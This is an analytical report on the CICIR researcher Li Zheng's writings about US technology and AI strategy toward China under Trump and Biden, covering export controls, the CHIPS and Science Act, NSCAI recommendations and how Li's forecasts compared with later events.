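# Li Zheng on US AI and technology strategy under Trump and Biden

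## Who Li Zheng is and which US policies are at issue

Li Zheng (李峥) is a Chinese specialist on the United States at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank in Beijing. Since at least 2020, Li has written about how Washington uses technology policy, and more recently AI policy, in its rivalry with China. The policies at issue date from Donald Trump's first term (2017–2021) and Joe Biden's presidency (2021–2025), when the US government cut several Chinese technology companies off from American suppliers, began to subsidise chip factories at home, and put AI near the centre of its plans for staying ahead of China. Li sees these policies as part of one long contest but thinks the two presidents fought it differently.

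### Li's post and institute

Li's most recent reliably stated job title is deputy director of CICIR's Institute of American Studies. It comes from the byline of Li (2025), *以合作开启AI“20万亿美元时代”* ("Opening AI's '20-trillion-dollar era' through cooperation"), published on 17 January 2025 on Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the newspaper Global Times. Li's Huanqiu bylines in 2021 and 2022 gave the title of associate researcher, a middle rank, so the promotion came between 2022 and January 2025. Li's author page on China-US Focus, an English-language commentary site, still gives the outdated title "Assistant Research Processor", presumably a slip for "professor", above commentaries as late as March 2026.

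CICIR is close to the Chinese state. Western specialists on Chinese intelligence commonly describe it as attached to the Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service. Its leaders also help develop official doctrine. Fu (2024) signs *总体国家安全观的理论建构、实践探索与世界意义*, an article on the theory and practice of China's "holistic" national security doctrine, as both a vice-president of CICIR and deputy secretary-general of a research centre devoted to that doctrine. Fu credits the doctrine with raising the Communist Party's understanding of national security to a new height. These ties don't show what Li personally thinks, but they do mean that Li is not an outside critic of Chinese policy.

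A different Li Zheng has also written about US policy toward China. Wang and Li (2020), *全球疫情冲击背景下美国对华“脱钩”战略与应对*, is about America's "decoupling" strategy during the pandemic. Its second author is 李征, then a doctoral student in economics at Jilin University, whose name has a different second character in Chinese from the CICIR researcher's. The paper is useful background on US policy, but it is not evidence of the CICIR researcher's views. The two researchers are easy to confuse because Hoyle (2021) cites both in *Mind the Gap*, a survey of Chinese academic writing on decoupling for the New Zealand Contemporary China Research Centre.

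### What Li has written

Most of Li's work in English consists of short commentaries for China-US Focus. The site's two most recent lists contain twenty of them, dated October 2020 to March 2026, and only about a third deal mainly with science or technology. Li is a generalist on the United States who often returns to technology. Commentaries in the older list also cover vaccines, ageing societies, food security and the US midterm elections, and later subjects include climate migration and Elon Musk's quarrel with Trump. Only two commentaries, from April 2023 and January 2024, are devoted to AI.

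The Huanqiu articles are written for Chinese readers and give more detail on US legislation. Three of them matter here. Li (2021), *Biden Wants To Change Tracks in US-China Technology Competition*, compared Biden's approach half a year into his presidency with Trump's; the website Watching America published the English translation. Li (2022), *芯片法案难圆美国芯片梦* ("The chips bill will struggle to fulfil America's chip dream"), assessed a bill then moving through Congress. The January 2025 article appeared a few days after new US export controls on AI.

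Hoyle also cites a paper on the motives behind "US-driven" decoupling in science and technology, from the first 2020 issue of *Contemporary International Relations*. Hoyle gives the author only as "Li, Zheng", but the journal is CICIR's own, so this is almost certainly the same person. By Hoyle's account, the paper treats China's lead in 5G mobile networks as a small-scale "Sputnik shock" for the United States, a reference to the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. In this view, the shock forces Washington to ask whether its innovation system and science diplomacy suit an era of great-power competition, and it could push the two countries towards separate international standards for basic technologies.

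### Strategic competition, export controls and decoupling

Since 2017, Washington has used the term "strategic competition" for a long rivalry with China across technology, the economy, military power and influence. This approach replaced engagement, under which the United States traded with China and drew it into international institutions while hedging against trouble. Wang and Li Zheng of Jilin attribute the change to China's rise. China became the world's second-largest economy in 2010, and Huawei and other Chinese firms then pulled ahead in 5G, so Americans could no longer take for granted their position as sole superpower or their technical lead. American officials have other complaints, including intellectual property theft and barriers to US companies in China. Hoyle found that Chinese academics seldom engage seriously with these complaints.

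The rivalry has continued under successive presidents. *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), an interview with the scholar Cai Cuihong on the Chinese news site Guancha.cn, traces rising pressure from Trump's first term through Biden's "small yard, high fence" (tight restrictions on a short list of critical technologies, with the rest left open) and into Trump's second term. In the 2021 article, Li likewise writes that the Biden administration still saw technology as a key part of strategic competition, linked to the economic, military and geopolitical rivalry.

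Export controls are rules that require a government licence to send listed goods, software or know-how abroad. For China, these are mainly advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can restrict particular products, or particular buyers by placing them on its Entity List. The standard example is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. As Wang and Li Zheng of Jilin recount, the bureau listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates in May 2019, so American suppliers needed a licence to sell to them. A year later it extended the licence requirement to any company supplying Huawei with products that contained US technology. This affected many firms outside the United States, since chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea also rely on American tools.

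Controls also hurt the seller, because a company that loses Chinese customers has less to spend on research. Wang and their co-author argue that this eventually weakens American innovation. The objection has persisted, and when Washington issued its January 2025 controls, Li pointed out that Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, strongly opposed them.

Decoupling means cutting the trade, investment, research and supply ties between the US and Chinese technology sectors. Export controls are one way to do this, though a government can use them without wanting a full break. According to Hoyle, before the 2008 financial crisis the Chinese term usually referred to a theory that emerging economies could grow without depending on rich ones, which was good news for China. Since Trump's election, Chinese scholars have used it for a much gloomier situation in which two countries depend on each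 other less and also want to cooperate less. Hoyle found that these scholars broadly agreed that the United States started the process in order to contain China, but differed widely on how far it would go.

Li was at first among those who doubted that the US and China would decouple in technology. Li (2020), in *Tech Prospects 10 Years Out*, describes such decoupling as a broken industrial chain, with incompatible standards, products and services on either side, and then gives reasons why it might not happen. In 2010 the two governments set up an Innovation Dialogue on the assumption that business interests would drive cooperation. Li writes that they were too optimistic, because the security worries of the US military and intelligence agencies outweighed those interests, but that a forecast of complete decoupling might be just as wrong in the other direction.

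Li's reasoning is mostly economic. Every technology company would like its own ecosystem, so in a sense companies are always trying to decouple, but they usually fail in the market. Li's example is Microsoft, which launched a mobile operating system in 2010 to compete with Apple and Google and had failed by 2014. A separate Chinese or American system would likewise lose to rivals with lower development costs unless it worked better than the existing one, and whoever had chosen to decouple would bear the loss. The weak point in this argument is that Microsoft's customers were free to go elsewhere, whereas a government can forbid the alternative. Li partly concedes this by declining to predict the outcome.

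By October of that year, Washington had widened its restrictions from specific companies such as Huawei to companies and products based on their nationality, Li (2020) observed in *Keeping One's Head in the Tech Arena*. The State Department's Clean Network plan of August 2020 called for cutting ties with Chinese companies in five areas.

### The four US measures

Four documents mark out US policy on AI and chips in these years.

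- February 2019: Trump signed an executive order launching the American AI Initiative, a federal effort to promote AI research and use.
- March 2021: The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary advisory body that Congress had created in 2018, published its final report on how the United States should compete in AI.
- 9 August 2022: Biden signed the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip production and authorises spending on research. It grew out of a Senate bill of 2021, the US Innovation and Competition Act, as Sun and Wang (2022), in *U.S. CHIPS Act Serves No One*, explain.
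- 30 October 2023: Biden signed an executive order on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI, the occasion of Biden (2023), *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order*. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, within hours of returning to office, according to China Focus, in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*.

The four differ greatly in legal force. The Act is a statute that only Congress can repeal. An executive order directs federal agencies until a president revokes it, and the Commission could only make recommendations. None of the four is primarily an export-control measure, so a comparison limited to them would miss much of what Li writes about.

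Li discussed one of the four, the CHIPS and Science Act, in the Huanqiu article of 20 July 2022, three weeks before the bill was signed. A year earlier, Li had discussed the bills that led to it. There is no known comment by Li on the 2019 initiative, the Commission's report or the 2023 order. Li may still have discussed them, particularly the 2019 initiative, which is older than most of the writings described above. Any comparison between Li's ideas and those three documents is therefore this report's own, and Li may not agree with it.

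### How much the articles can show

Li's 2021 article is an opinion piece of about a thousand words, which leaves little room for proof. Li states that two American policy reports had a profound impact on Biden's technology policy, on the grounds that the policy came to resemble their recommendations. The reports may have had that influence, or their authors and Biden's staff may have drawn on the same ideas then current in Washington. Li does not try to determine which explanation is right.

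Censorship and professional caution are a harder problem. Hoyle points out that mainland academics publish within a "permission space", but adds that this does not make their views insincere. Newspaper columns are presumably subject to the same limits, perhaps applied more strictly. Li's agreement with the official line is therefore weak evidence of what Li thinks, and passages that add something the line does not require are better evidence.

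The reaction to the CHIPS and Science Act illustrates the difference. State media and trade bodies joined the government in condemning it, as the South China Morning Post reported in *China condemns US Chips and Science act amid headwinds in semiconductor self-sufficiency*. A Global Times editorial, *美国活成了它自己“最讨厌”的样子* (2022) ("America has become what it 'hates most'"), compared the United States to a pupil who cuts off the electricity at a classmate's home before an exam. Li had made a similar charge in the same newspaper's opinion pages three weeks earlier, arguing that the bill would force companies to take sides and set a dangerous precedent. But Li spent most of the article on the practical limits of American chip subsidies and told Chinese policymakers to learn from them and make their own policy more precise, which suggests that Li wanted to do more than denounce Washington.

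Treating Li's recommendations as signals from Beijing would also be a mistake. Many Chinese scholars recommend roughly the same things. Hoyle found them advising China to stay open to the world while becoming more self-reliant, which is close to Li's advice on chips. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段*, a journal article on the new stage of US-China AI rivalry under Trump's second term, Lu and Cai (2025) see considerable room for cooperation on AI safety, as Li does. Whether this agreement reflects official guidance or a shared professional opinion that officials may or may not heed can't be determined from the articles alone.

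The few articles available give little support to the expectation that Li would be conciliatory in English and tougher in Chinese. Li's call for joint research between the United States and China, for example, was written in Chinese and came days after US controls that some US media called the toughest yet on Chinese AI.

Translation causes smaller distortions. The English version of the 2021 article has a "triple threat" to China where Li wrote of three challenges (三重挑战). Li wrote that American research money plunders talent from the whole world, which the translator rendered as "robbing the world of Chinese talent". Li also mistakenly attributed the first of the two American reports to a group under a congressional China task force. The translation correctly names the Working Group on Science and Technology in U.S.-China Relations, a body of outside experts. A reader of the English alone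 would overestimate Li's alarm and miss the error about who was advising Washington.

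## How Li contrasts Trump's restrictions with Biden's investment

Li's central argument is that Trump tried to win the technology rivalry mainly by holding China back, while Biden kept most of Trump's restrictions and added a large effort to speed up American research and industry. Between October 2020 and July 2021, Li went from hopeful to wary about Biden's investment plans and came to see his approach as the more serious challenge to China.

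### Tech fatalism

Li (2021), in *Avoiding Tech Fatalism*, published two days after Biden's inauguration, attacked a pessimistic view of the rivalry that Li found in the American media. Li calls it tech fatalism. It runs as follows:

1. The United States and China are in a virtual cold war over technology, each with its own model of development, and there is no outcome in which both gain.
2. Whoever wins will dominate the world's technology.
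3. The two countries therefore fall into a technological "Thucydides trap", after the Greek historian who blamed a war on Sparta's fear of a rising Athens. To stop China catching up, Washington concentrates on holding back Chinese technology and does less to improve its own.
4. The result is decoupling, and other countries may have to choose sides.

Li objects that this belief can be self-fulfilling. Li doesn't explain how, but presumably a government that expects its rival to cut it off eventually has a reason to cut off the rival first.

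One of Li's three reasons for expecting something better from Biden is that his team talked about investing in basic research and American competitiveness, whereas Trump had blamed China for American decline. Li inferred that Biden would worry more about the harm tough measures would do to American innovators, and would show more restraint.

Li also argues that cyberattacks threaten everyone, citing the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers used software updates to get into US government agencies and private organisations. Li thinks that China and the United States, as the main victims of such attacks, may want to resume the cooperation they had under Obama. The 21st Century China Center's *Meeting the China Challenge* (2020), written by American experts on China and technology, describes that cooperation less favourably. It says that Beijing promised to stop hacking companies for commercial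 gain, but Chinese intruders started again after a brief pause. Washington regards China as one of the main attackers, so it is unlikely to see China as a fellow victim.

Li's remaining reason is that the pandemic didn't break the technology supply chain or even slow the release of new products. But everyone tries to keep the chain together in a pandemic, so its survival is weak evidence about what happens when a government cuts the links on purpose. Li's argument therefore depends mostly on the expectation about Biden.

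### Trump's restrictions and their cost

Li (2025), in *What Tech Policy Might Look Like Under Trump 2.0*, identified three goals in Trump's first-term technology policy toward China. The first was to replace "win-win cooperation" with strategic competition, so the government tightened controls on investment and exports and warned universities and companies about Chinese espionage. The second was to weaken China's leading technology companies, including Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The third was to make the United States and its allies less reliant on Chinese technology, chiefly through the Clean Network plan. Japan and Australia largely supported this, while many European governments were more cautious.

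None of the three goals involves improving American technology. This is partly because Li was listing policies aimed at China, which would leave out domestic programmes. But in October 2020 Li had explained why Washington might prefer restriction. The United States had neglected basic research for so long that its lead in some frontier technologies was weakening, and its companies struggled to compete commercially with strong foreign rivals. Governments everywhere were also starting to put information security ahead of commercial interests. Limiting a rival's innovation and its foreign markets was therefore more likely to succeed than trying to out-innovate it.

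Li used the term "digital decapitation" for the resulting method of using American near-monopolies to cut a company off from its key suppliers and sources of finance. Li warned that other countries could copy it. They may lack America's hold over key technologies, but they can restrict American companies' access to markets, money and data.

Li's best example of a restriction that hurts the United States itself is the treatment of foreign students and researchers. *U.S. Brain Blocking Isn't Smart* (Li and Zheng, 2020), which Li wrote with a CICIR colleague, described a "brain circulation" in which Chinese scientists trained in America, some went home and taught others, and many of those students then went to America. From 2018 the Trump administration investigated Chinese students and visiting scholars, shortened their visas and barred some from certain subjects. During the pandemic it tried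 to remove foreign students whose courses had moved online, but backed down after universities including Harvard and MIT sued. Li and Zheng expect the harm to build up for a long time before anyone can see it. Skilled people move easily, and other countries will compete for the people America turns away.

American figures support the main point. The 21st Century China Center's working group found that American universities awarded 66,690 science and engineering doctorates to Chinese students between 2000 and 2017. Of the Chinese graduates in the two groups tracked, 83 per cent were still in the United States after five years and 90 per cent after ten, the highest rates for any nationality. These numbers suggest that exclusion would deprive the United States of many scientists and engineers, but also that people with doctorates circulated less than Li and Zheng imply.

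Li and Zheng are less convincing on Trump's motives. They say Washington had produced no concrete evidence of students carrying technology home to the Chinese military, and that Trump's real aim was to reserve universities for Americans and halt a trend towards diversity that favoured progressives. They offer little evidence that this was his aim. The working group thought the government was right to worry about espionage and theft, but still concluded that broad limits on foreign researchers would do more harm than good. Li's case against the restrictions would have been just as strong without the claim about Trump's motives.

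### Biden's two-sided strategy

Li contrasts Trump's restrictions with Biden's investment most fully in the Huanqiu article of July 2021. It opens with Biden's first visit as president to the intelligence agencies, where he complained that the United States had fallen from first to eighth in the world in research spending as a share of GDP, while China had risen from ninth to second.

According to Li, Biden and Trump saw the same threat but judged America's abilities differently. Li implies that Trump's policy relied on two beliefs, that decoupling would automatically bring factories and skilled people back to the United States and that it would slow China down. Biden's team held neither belief and thought the United States would win by making better use of the traditional strengths of its innovation system, which the government had to actively stimulate.

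Li writes that Biden most wanted to stimulate "accelerators" (加速器), technologies or investments that speed up progress in many other fields. The English translation calls them "gas pedals" and omits the phrase "from both the positive and the negative side" (从正反两方面), which describes how Biden seeks to widen the gap between the two countries' accelerators. The phrase presumably means speeding up America's and slowing down China's. Li also writes that Biden "fully inherited" (全面继承) Trump's suppression of Chinese technology companies. Li claims that Biden both restricted and invested, but a reader of the English could easily conclude that he had replaced restriction with investment.

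Li doesn't explain why Biden's team kept the restrictions if it did not believe that decoupling would hold China back. Jon Bateman's reasoning in the Carnegie Endowment's *U.S.-China Technological "Decoupling"* (2022) suggests an answer. Bateman recommended investment as the main effort, but investment takes years to produce results, so restrictions could give the United States more time in fields where China was close to a lasting advantage. Someone who holds this view can want some restrictions now while doubting that they will stop China in the long run.

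Bateman's account of US policy also broadly agrees with Li's. Early American measures were mainly "defensive", meaning restrictions. Washington had lately paid more attention to "offensive" measures such as research and education, but the restrictions kept multiplying.

### The two American reports

Li traces Biden's approach to two American reports and complains that outsiders noticed the decoupling in them but missed the new thinking about how to compete.

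The first is *Meeting the China Challenge*, which Li misattributed to a congressional task force. Peter Cowhey, a dean at the University of California San Diego, chaired the 28-member working group that wrote it. The members came from universities, companies and think tanks, and their parent task force had one chair from the same university and one from the Asia Society. Li may have confused that task force with the China Task Force that Republicans in the House of Representatives had at the time. The error does little to weaken Li's argument, because the working group's members did intend their report to guide the next president's transition team.

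Li is right that the working group blamed "American policy errors, not Chinese actions" for American weaknesses. Its members wanted federal research and development funding to rise from 0.61 per cent of GDP in 2018 to at least 1 per cent. They also found that the United States led in every fast-moving field they had examined, and thought that some politicians had panicked. This fairly confident view of American abilities is very close to the one Li attributes to Biden.

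Li leaves out the less friendly parts of the report. The working group accused China of hacking, industrial espionage and subsidies on a scale no other country matched. Li describes the group's strategy as "small yard, high fence" and "selective decoupling". The group used the first phrase for barriers to people and investment, which it wanted to keep as narrow as possible, and presented its approach as an alternative to "radical decoupling". But it also wanted the United States and its allies to place strict export controls on equipment for making advanced chips. These would cover every Chinese company, private or state-owned, while still letting China buy finished chips for civilian use. The controls would slow one of China's most important accelerators, so even the report that Li associates with investment supports the "negative side" of the strategy.

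The second report is *Asymmetric Competition*, by the China Strategy Group. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Jared Cohen, who ran Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, led the group, which formed in July 2020, as Qu reported in *US-China tech war*. Its 15 members wrote in a private capacity, according to Axios's *Former Google CEO and others call for U.S.-China tech "bifurcation"* (2021). The group wanted a national centre for forecasting technology, easier immigration for skilled workers, and supply chains built around the United States and its allies. It also thought "some degree of disentangling is both inevitable and preferable".

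Li says the report divides the technology competition into four aspects: choke points, zero-sum competition, security risks and accelerators. It also treats technological progress as nonlinear, which is why Li thinks accelerators matter so much. If gains in one basic technology multiply gains elsewhere, a small lead in that technology can become a large lead overall.

Li takes "asymmetric competition" to mean a US strategy of focusing effort on different areas from China. In the passages that Axios quotes, "asymmetric" describes the problem that China "plays by a different set of rules", including corporate espionage and a blurred line between the state and private companies. Li's sense is closer to that of the first report, which urged Washington to build on "America's asymmetric advantages", such as its ability to attract talent.

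Besides the resemblance that Li points to, there is some evidence that the second report shaped Biden's policy. One of its main proposals was the T-12, an informal coalition of "techno-democracies". The Geneva Observer, in *An ambitious US plan to confront China's tech dominance*, reported that Secretary of State Antony Blinken and National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan backed the idea, and that Blinken's confirmation testimony borrowed language from an essay in which two of the group's members had first proposed it. Schmidt also chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in these months, which gave the group's ideas another route into government. But this evidence mostly concerns alliances, and Li's argument is mostly about investment.

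### What Biden changed, and why it worried Li

Li describes three changes in policy, the first of which is more money for research. The bill then before Congress would put $190 billion over five years into basic research and development at the National Science Foundation, the Department of Energy, NASA and other agencies. Biden's budget request would give the National Science Foundation $10.2 billion, a rise of 20 per cent. Li calls this an exponential leap, because basic research funding had previously grown roughly in line with inflation.

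"Exponential" is an exaggeration. A 20 per cent rise for the foundation means about $1.7 billion more in one year. The $190 billion comes to $38 billion a year. That is large compared with all federal spending on basic and applied research in 2019, which the 21st Century China Center's working group puts at $83.4 billion, but Li doesn't separate new money from what these agencies were already receiving. Both figures were also still only proposals, one from a bill and the other from a request.

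The second change is support for chip factories, through subsidies and tax breaks provisionally set at more than $50 billion. Li notes that this goes against the American tradition of small government. Li's explanation is that Americans had come to see the next generation of the chip industry as a "key accelerator" for defence, communications and AI, and now ranked it above ordinary infrastructure.

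The third is an attempt to use America's head start in negotiations over technology rules and digital trade. Li says that *Asymmetric Competition* recommends separating the two countries' digital economies, and that Washington was already doing this. Li gives no example, so this is the least well supported of the three.

Li then sets out three dangers for China. One is tougher competition for research projects, markets and above all people, as American money attracts talent from around the world. This follows from what Li and Zheng had written in October. If Trump was weakening America by driving researchers away, a president who welcomed and funded them would be a stronger opponent. Biden's interest in investment had been Li's first reason for optimism in January, but by July Li saw it as a reason for vigilance. Li warned that the strategy was especially worth watching because its effects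 would attract little attention in the short term.

Li also worries that the global system of science and technology could split in two, and not only because of sanctions. If the two governments focus on different areas, each country may develop technologies for different markets and purposes, until the two have little in common. Investment could therefore cause some of the separation Li had hoped it would prevent.

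The last danger is that the United States changes lanes (换道). Li argues that with more money for research, Washington would feel less anxious about China overtaking it and would stop competing head-on in 5G and basic applications of AI. It would instead try to regain dominance in less mature fields, such as strong AI (general, human-like AI), quantum computing and genetic engineering. Results would take longer to appear, and other countries would find it harder to catch up.

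*Meeting the China Challenge* partly supports this. It advised policymakers to aim for where technology was going and criticised US 5G policy for concentrating on the first generation of equipment. But it did not propose abandoning 5G, which was one of its four case studies, and it said that later versions of the networks would give American companies new openings. Its aim is more fairly described as overtaking China in later stages of the same technology.

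### The American AI Initiative as a test

Trump's American AI Initiative was largely about promoting AI at home, so it is too simple to say that Trump restricted and Biden invested. The executive order, which the Federal Register published as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), directed agencies to treat AI as a research priority, open more government data and computing power to researchers, plan for technical standards, reduce barriers to the use of AI, and train more workers. Most of these measures would also fit Li's description of Biden.

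Other parts of the order fit Li's description of Trump. It called for an action plan, which could be classified, to protect America's advantage in AI from "strategic competitors and adversarial nations". It also gave American citizens preference in fellowships and training. That was a narrow way to look for talent because, according to the working group's figures, foreign students earned half or more of American doctorates in engineering, mathematics and computer science.

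GZERO Media, in *The US Finally Has An Artificial Intelligence Strategy (Sort of)*, judged the order to be mainly defensive and warned that Washington might cut off the foreign talent and money that Silicon Valley relied on. From the text alone, this seems overstated, since the action plan takes up one short section and most of the rest is about promotion. That section could still matter more than the longer ones if agencies act on it.

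The lack of new funding is the better argument for Li's view. The order named no sum and only told agencies to budget an "appropriate" amount. The Associated Press (2019) reported that the administration left funding to Congress, and Axios noted in *Trump to lay out an AI plan* that the White House had announced no new resources.

Some funding did follow under Trump. The *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum Information Science Research and Development Summary*, an official budget document, describes a plan to double non-defence research spending on both technologies by 2022. AIwire (2020) gives the AI figures as $1.118 billion enacted for 2020 and $1.503 billion proposed for 2021. This 34 per cent rise is proportionally larger than the National Science Foundation increase that so impressed Li, but amounts to less than $400 million. Federal News Network reported that Trump's budget would have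 raised AI funding at the expense of other research.

Li's contrast needs a small correction, because Trump also wanted to invest in AI. He favoured it within a research budget that was otherwise under pressure, whereas Biden proposed to enlarge the whole budget. This difference matters for Li's argument because accelerators such as AI are useful only when there is other research for them to speed up.

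Within days, the Chinese commentator Liu (2019) attacked the order in *Think Trump's unfair AI initiative first before bashing China*, written for the state broadcaster CGTN. Liu said American talk of a technology contest showed "a typical Cold War mentality". Liu also accused Washington of a double standard because it had criticised the Chinese state's role in the economy for years, yet Trump was now backing AI with the "full resources of the federal government", a phrase that does not appear in the order.

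Liu and Li both reject the idea that one country's gain in technology must be the other's loss, and both note the awkwardness of a small-government country turning to state support. Liu mainly wants to expose this as hypocrisy, while Li, writing two years later, sees it as a sign that Washington had become serious and asks what China would have to do to keep its own scientists.

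## Li's forecasts and what Washington did

Biden restricted China's access to technology far more than Li expected in January 2021, and Congress spent much less on science than Li expected that July. Li's forecasts about chip subsidies and American interest in strong AI were more accurate. The forecasts for Trump's second term are harder to judge, because Li allowed for both tighter controls and some easing, and both have happened.

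### The Commission's plan

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) published its final report in March 2021, between Li's two articles on Biden. The Commission made detailed proposals for both investment and restriction, which is good evidence that people in Washington planned the two together.

In the Commission's *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work proposed about $35 billion for chip manufacturing and $40 billion for AI research, and called the second sum "a modest down payment". NSCAI's *Chapter 11* (2021) proposed that Congress double non-defence spending on AI research every year, from about $1 billion in 2020, until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Congress would also create a National Technology Foundation, eventually costing $20 billion a year, to turn research into working products.

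The summary of NSCAI's *Chapter 14* calls out-innovating rivals the "dominant component" of any American strategy, but adds that export controls should slow rivals' efforts to build their own industries in sensitive technologies with defence uses. The Commission thought controls on AI algorithms would fail because algorithms were already widely available. It thought controls on hardware were more promising, since only a few countries make the best chipmaking machines.

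The detailed proposals in NSCAI's *Chapter 14* (2021) therefore concentrate on lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan would normally refuse licences to sell China extreme ultraviolet machines, which make the most advanced chips, or argon fluoride immersion machines, an older type that can still make fairly advanced ones. The aim was to stay two generations ahead of China. The Commission proposed much milder rules for AI chips. Sellers would certify that buyers would not use high-end chips for abuses such as mass surveillance, and would report sales to China. The Commission warned that sweeping controls on general-use chips could do the American industry more harm than good.

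The Commission also argued against a general break with China. NSCAI's *Chapter 9* says American and Chinese researchers, companies and markets are so closely connected that cutting the ties could harm Americans, and that these ties often benefit both sides and help AI advance. The Commission held that the United States could compete without "severing all technology commerce" and recommended "targeted disentanglement" in key sectors as part of a larger strategy.

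American officials defended targeted controls as a supplement to investment. *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*, in The Financial Express, quoted a Commission official as saying that "our No. 1 'protect' strategy is to run faster" than China's chip industry. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024), then under Republican control, put more weight on restriction and wanted the United States to invest in innovation "while denying and delaying" China's access to critical technologies. It argued mainly that China could not make advanced chips without technology and know-how from a small group of democracies, which gave those countries an unusual chance to act together.

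### Restraint under Biden

The forecast that Li made in January 2021, that Biden would show more restraint than Trump, was wrong.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration issued the broadest controls on technology exports in a generation, as Wilse-Samson, in *Chapter 4*, of an online textbook, describes them. The new rules:

- banned sales to China of advanced chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, which companies use to train AI models;
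- banned sales of advanced chipmaking equipment;
- restricted Americans from helping China develop chips;
- covered foreign products made with American technology.

Trump had used a similar rule on foreign products against Huawei in 2020. Biden extended it from one company to much of China's advanced chip industry.

Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, count four far-reaching updates to US export controls in the Biden administration's final months. Two of them, issued on 2 December 2024, added 140 companies to the Entity List, widened the rule on foreign products and restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

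Li was right that the cost to American companies was a serious argument against controls. The Commission had made the same argument and recommended nothing close to a ban on AI chips. But by September 2022 the administration had a more ambitious goal. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in a speech that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough, and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible". Given that goal, a control can still look worthwhile when American companies lose money, provided it hurts China more.

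Sullivan later defended the chip rules as "carefully tailored" to the most advanced technology. That is a fair description of the number of products restricted, since China could still buy most kinds of chip. But it is less convincing given what the restricted chips do, because they are accelerators in Li's sense and even narrow rules can cover the things China most wants.

By January 2025, Li saw a smaller difference between Biden and Trump. Li wrote that Biden had generally kept Trump's policies, but with more dialogue. Li's examples were the renewal of the two countries' science and technology agreement and a new exchange of information on export controls, which had "to some extent slowed the decline of mutual trust". This describes Biden's record better than the original forecast did, because Biden talked to Beijing more than Trump had but did not restrict it less.

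### The leap in funding

In July 2021 Li took a research bill and the planned chip subsidies as signs that American funding was about to rise sharply. The CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022 provided the chip subsidies, more than $50 billion, but not most of the extra research money.

The reason is that Congress usually funds programmes in two steps. It authorises a sum, which works like a target, and then appropriates money, usually one year at a time. Agencies can spend only what Congress appropriates. The Act both authorised and appropriated money for chips, as Inside Higher Ed explains, but it mostly set targets for science, which later Congresses did not have to meet.

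Congress funded science below the levels authorised in the CHIPS and Science Act from the start. The Act authorised $22.4 billion for three science agencies in 2023, and Congress provided $19.6 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CHIPS and Science Funding Update*. The gap then grew. The National Science Foundation's authorised level for 2026 was $17.8 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* (2026). Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, slightly less than half that amount, according to ASME's *Congress Finalizes Most FY 2026 Appropriations*.

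The rise that Biden requested in 2021, which had so impressed Li, implies that the foundation's budget was then about $8.5 billion. Li had expected research funding to grow faster than inflation, but five years later the foundation's budget was only about 3 per cent higher, while prices had risen much more.

Non-defence spending on AI research also fell short. Under the Commission's plan, it would have reached $16 billion in 2025, but the actual figure was roughly $3.3 billion, according to CSIS's *Innovation Lightbulb*. The Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation* finds that it had stayed near that level for four years.

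Li was not the only writer to treat proposals as settled policy. The journal article *拜登政府对华科技战略的梯次化特点* argues, much as Li does, that Biden's technology strategy moved from weakening the rival (弱他) towards strengthening the United States (自强). As evidence it cites a record federal research budget of $210 billion for 2024, but Biden had only requested that amount.

The Act also forbids companies that accept its chip subsidies from materially expanding advanced chip production in China for ten years, with exceptions for older kinds of chip. This supports Li's complaint in July 2022 that the bill would force companies to take sides. It also supports Li's claim that Biden worked on both the positive and the negative side, since the same law paid companies to build in America and limited what they could build in China.

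### Changing lanes to strong AI

In July 2021, Li warned that the United States might shift its focus to strong AI. There was only slight evidence at the time that Washington meant to do so. The Commission listed research towards "more general AI" last among its eleven priorities, after subjects such as privacy and the testing of AI systems.

Li was largely right about where American effort would go. General-purpose AI is now at the centre of the technology rivalry, and American companies have invested heavily in it. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimates that American firms invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, almost twelve times the $9.3 billion Chinese firms invested. The comparison overstates the gap in total effort because it leaves out government money, and Beijing supports its AI industry in many ways.

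Li was wrong about how the United States would change lanes. Li expected federal research money to give Washington the confidence to do so, but that money never arrived, and companies did most of the spending. Private investment in 2024 was about thirty times what the government spent on non-defence AI research the following year. CSIS argues that public money still matters because it pays for early work that companies later build on. Federal agencies funded AI research from the 1950s onwards, including the first chatbot. That helps explain why American companies could change lanes, but not the timing.

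Zhou Chengxiong (2021), a Chinese commentator writing in the same newspaper, offered a better explanation in *积极应对美国的科技换道竞争*. The article uses Li's phrase and repeats Li's mistake about the congressional task force. But Zhou thinks that any technological leader naturally changes lanes, and that Biden's approach was aimed at every potential rival, not only China. Zhou compares changing lanes to building the first railway. Whoever lays the first track more or less decides the gauge, and latecomers must spend heavily to change it, but the first builder risks laying a line that leads nowhere. This explanation fits the history of AI well, since American companies had commercial reasons to pursue general AI whether or not China was catching up.

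Li also expected the change of lanes to calm American fears of being overtaken and to make it harder for others to catch up. American fears have grown instead. The introduction to Guancha.cn's August 2026 interview with Cai Cuihong describes alarm over Chinese models as "something close to panic" and mentions reports that the Trump administration had considered banning them. China moved into the new lane soon after the United States, and in late 2026 the strongest public models are American, but the best Chinese models are only some months behind.

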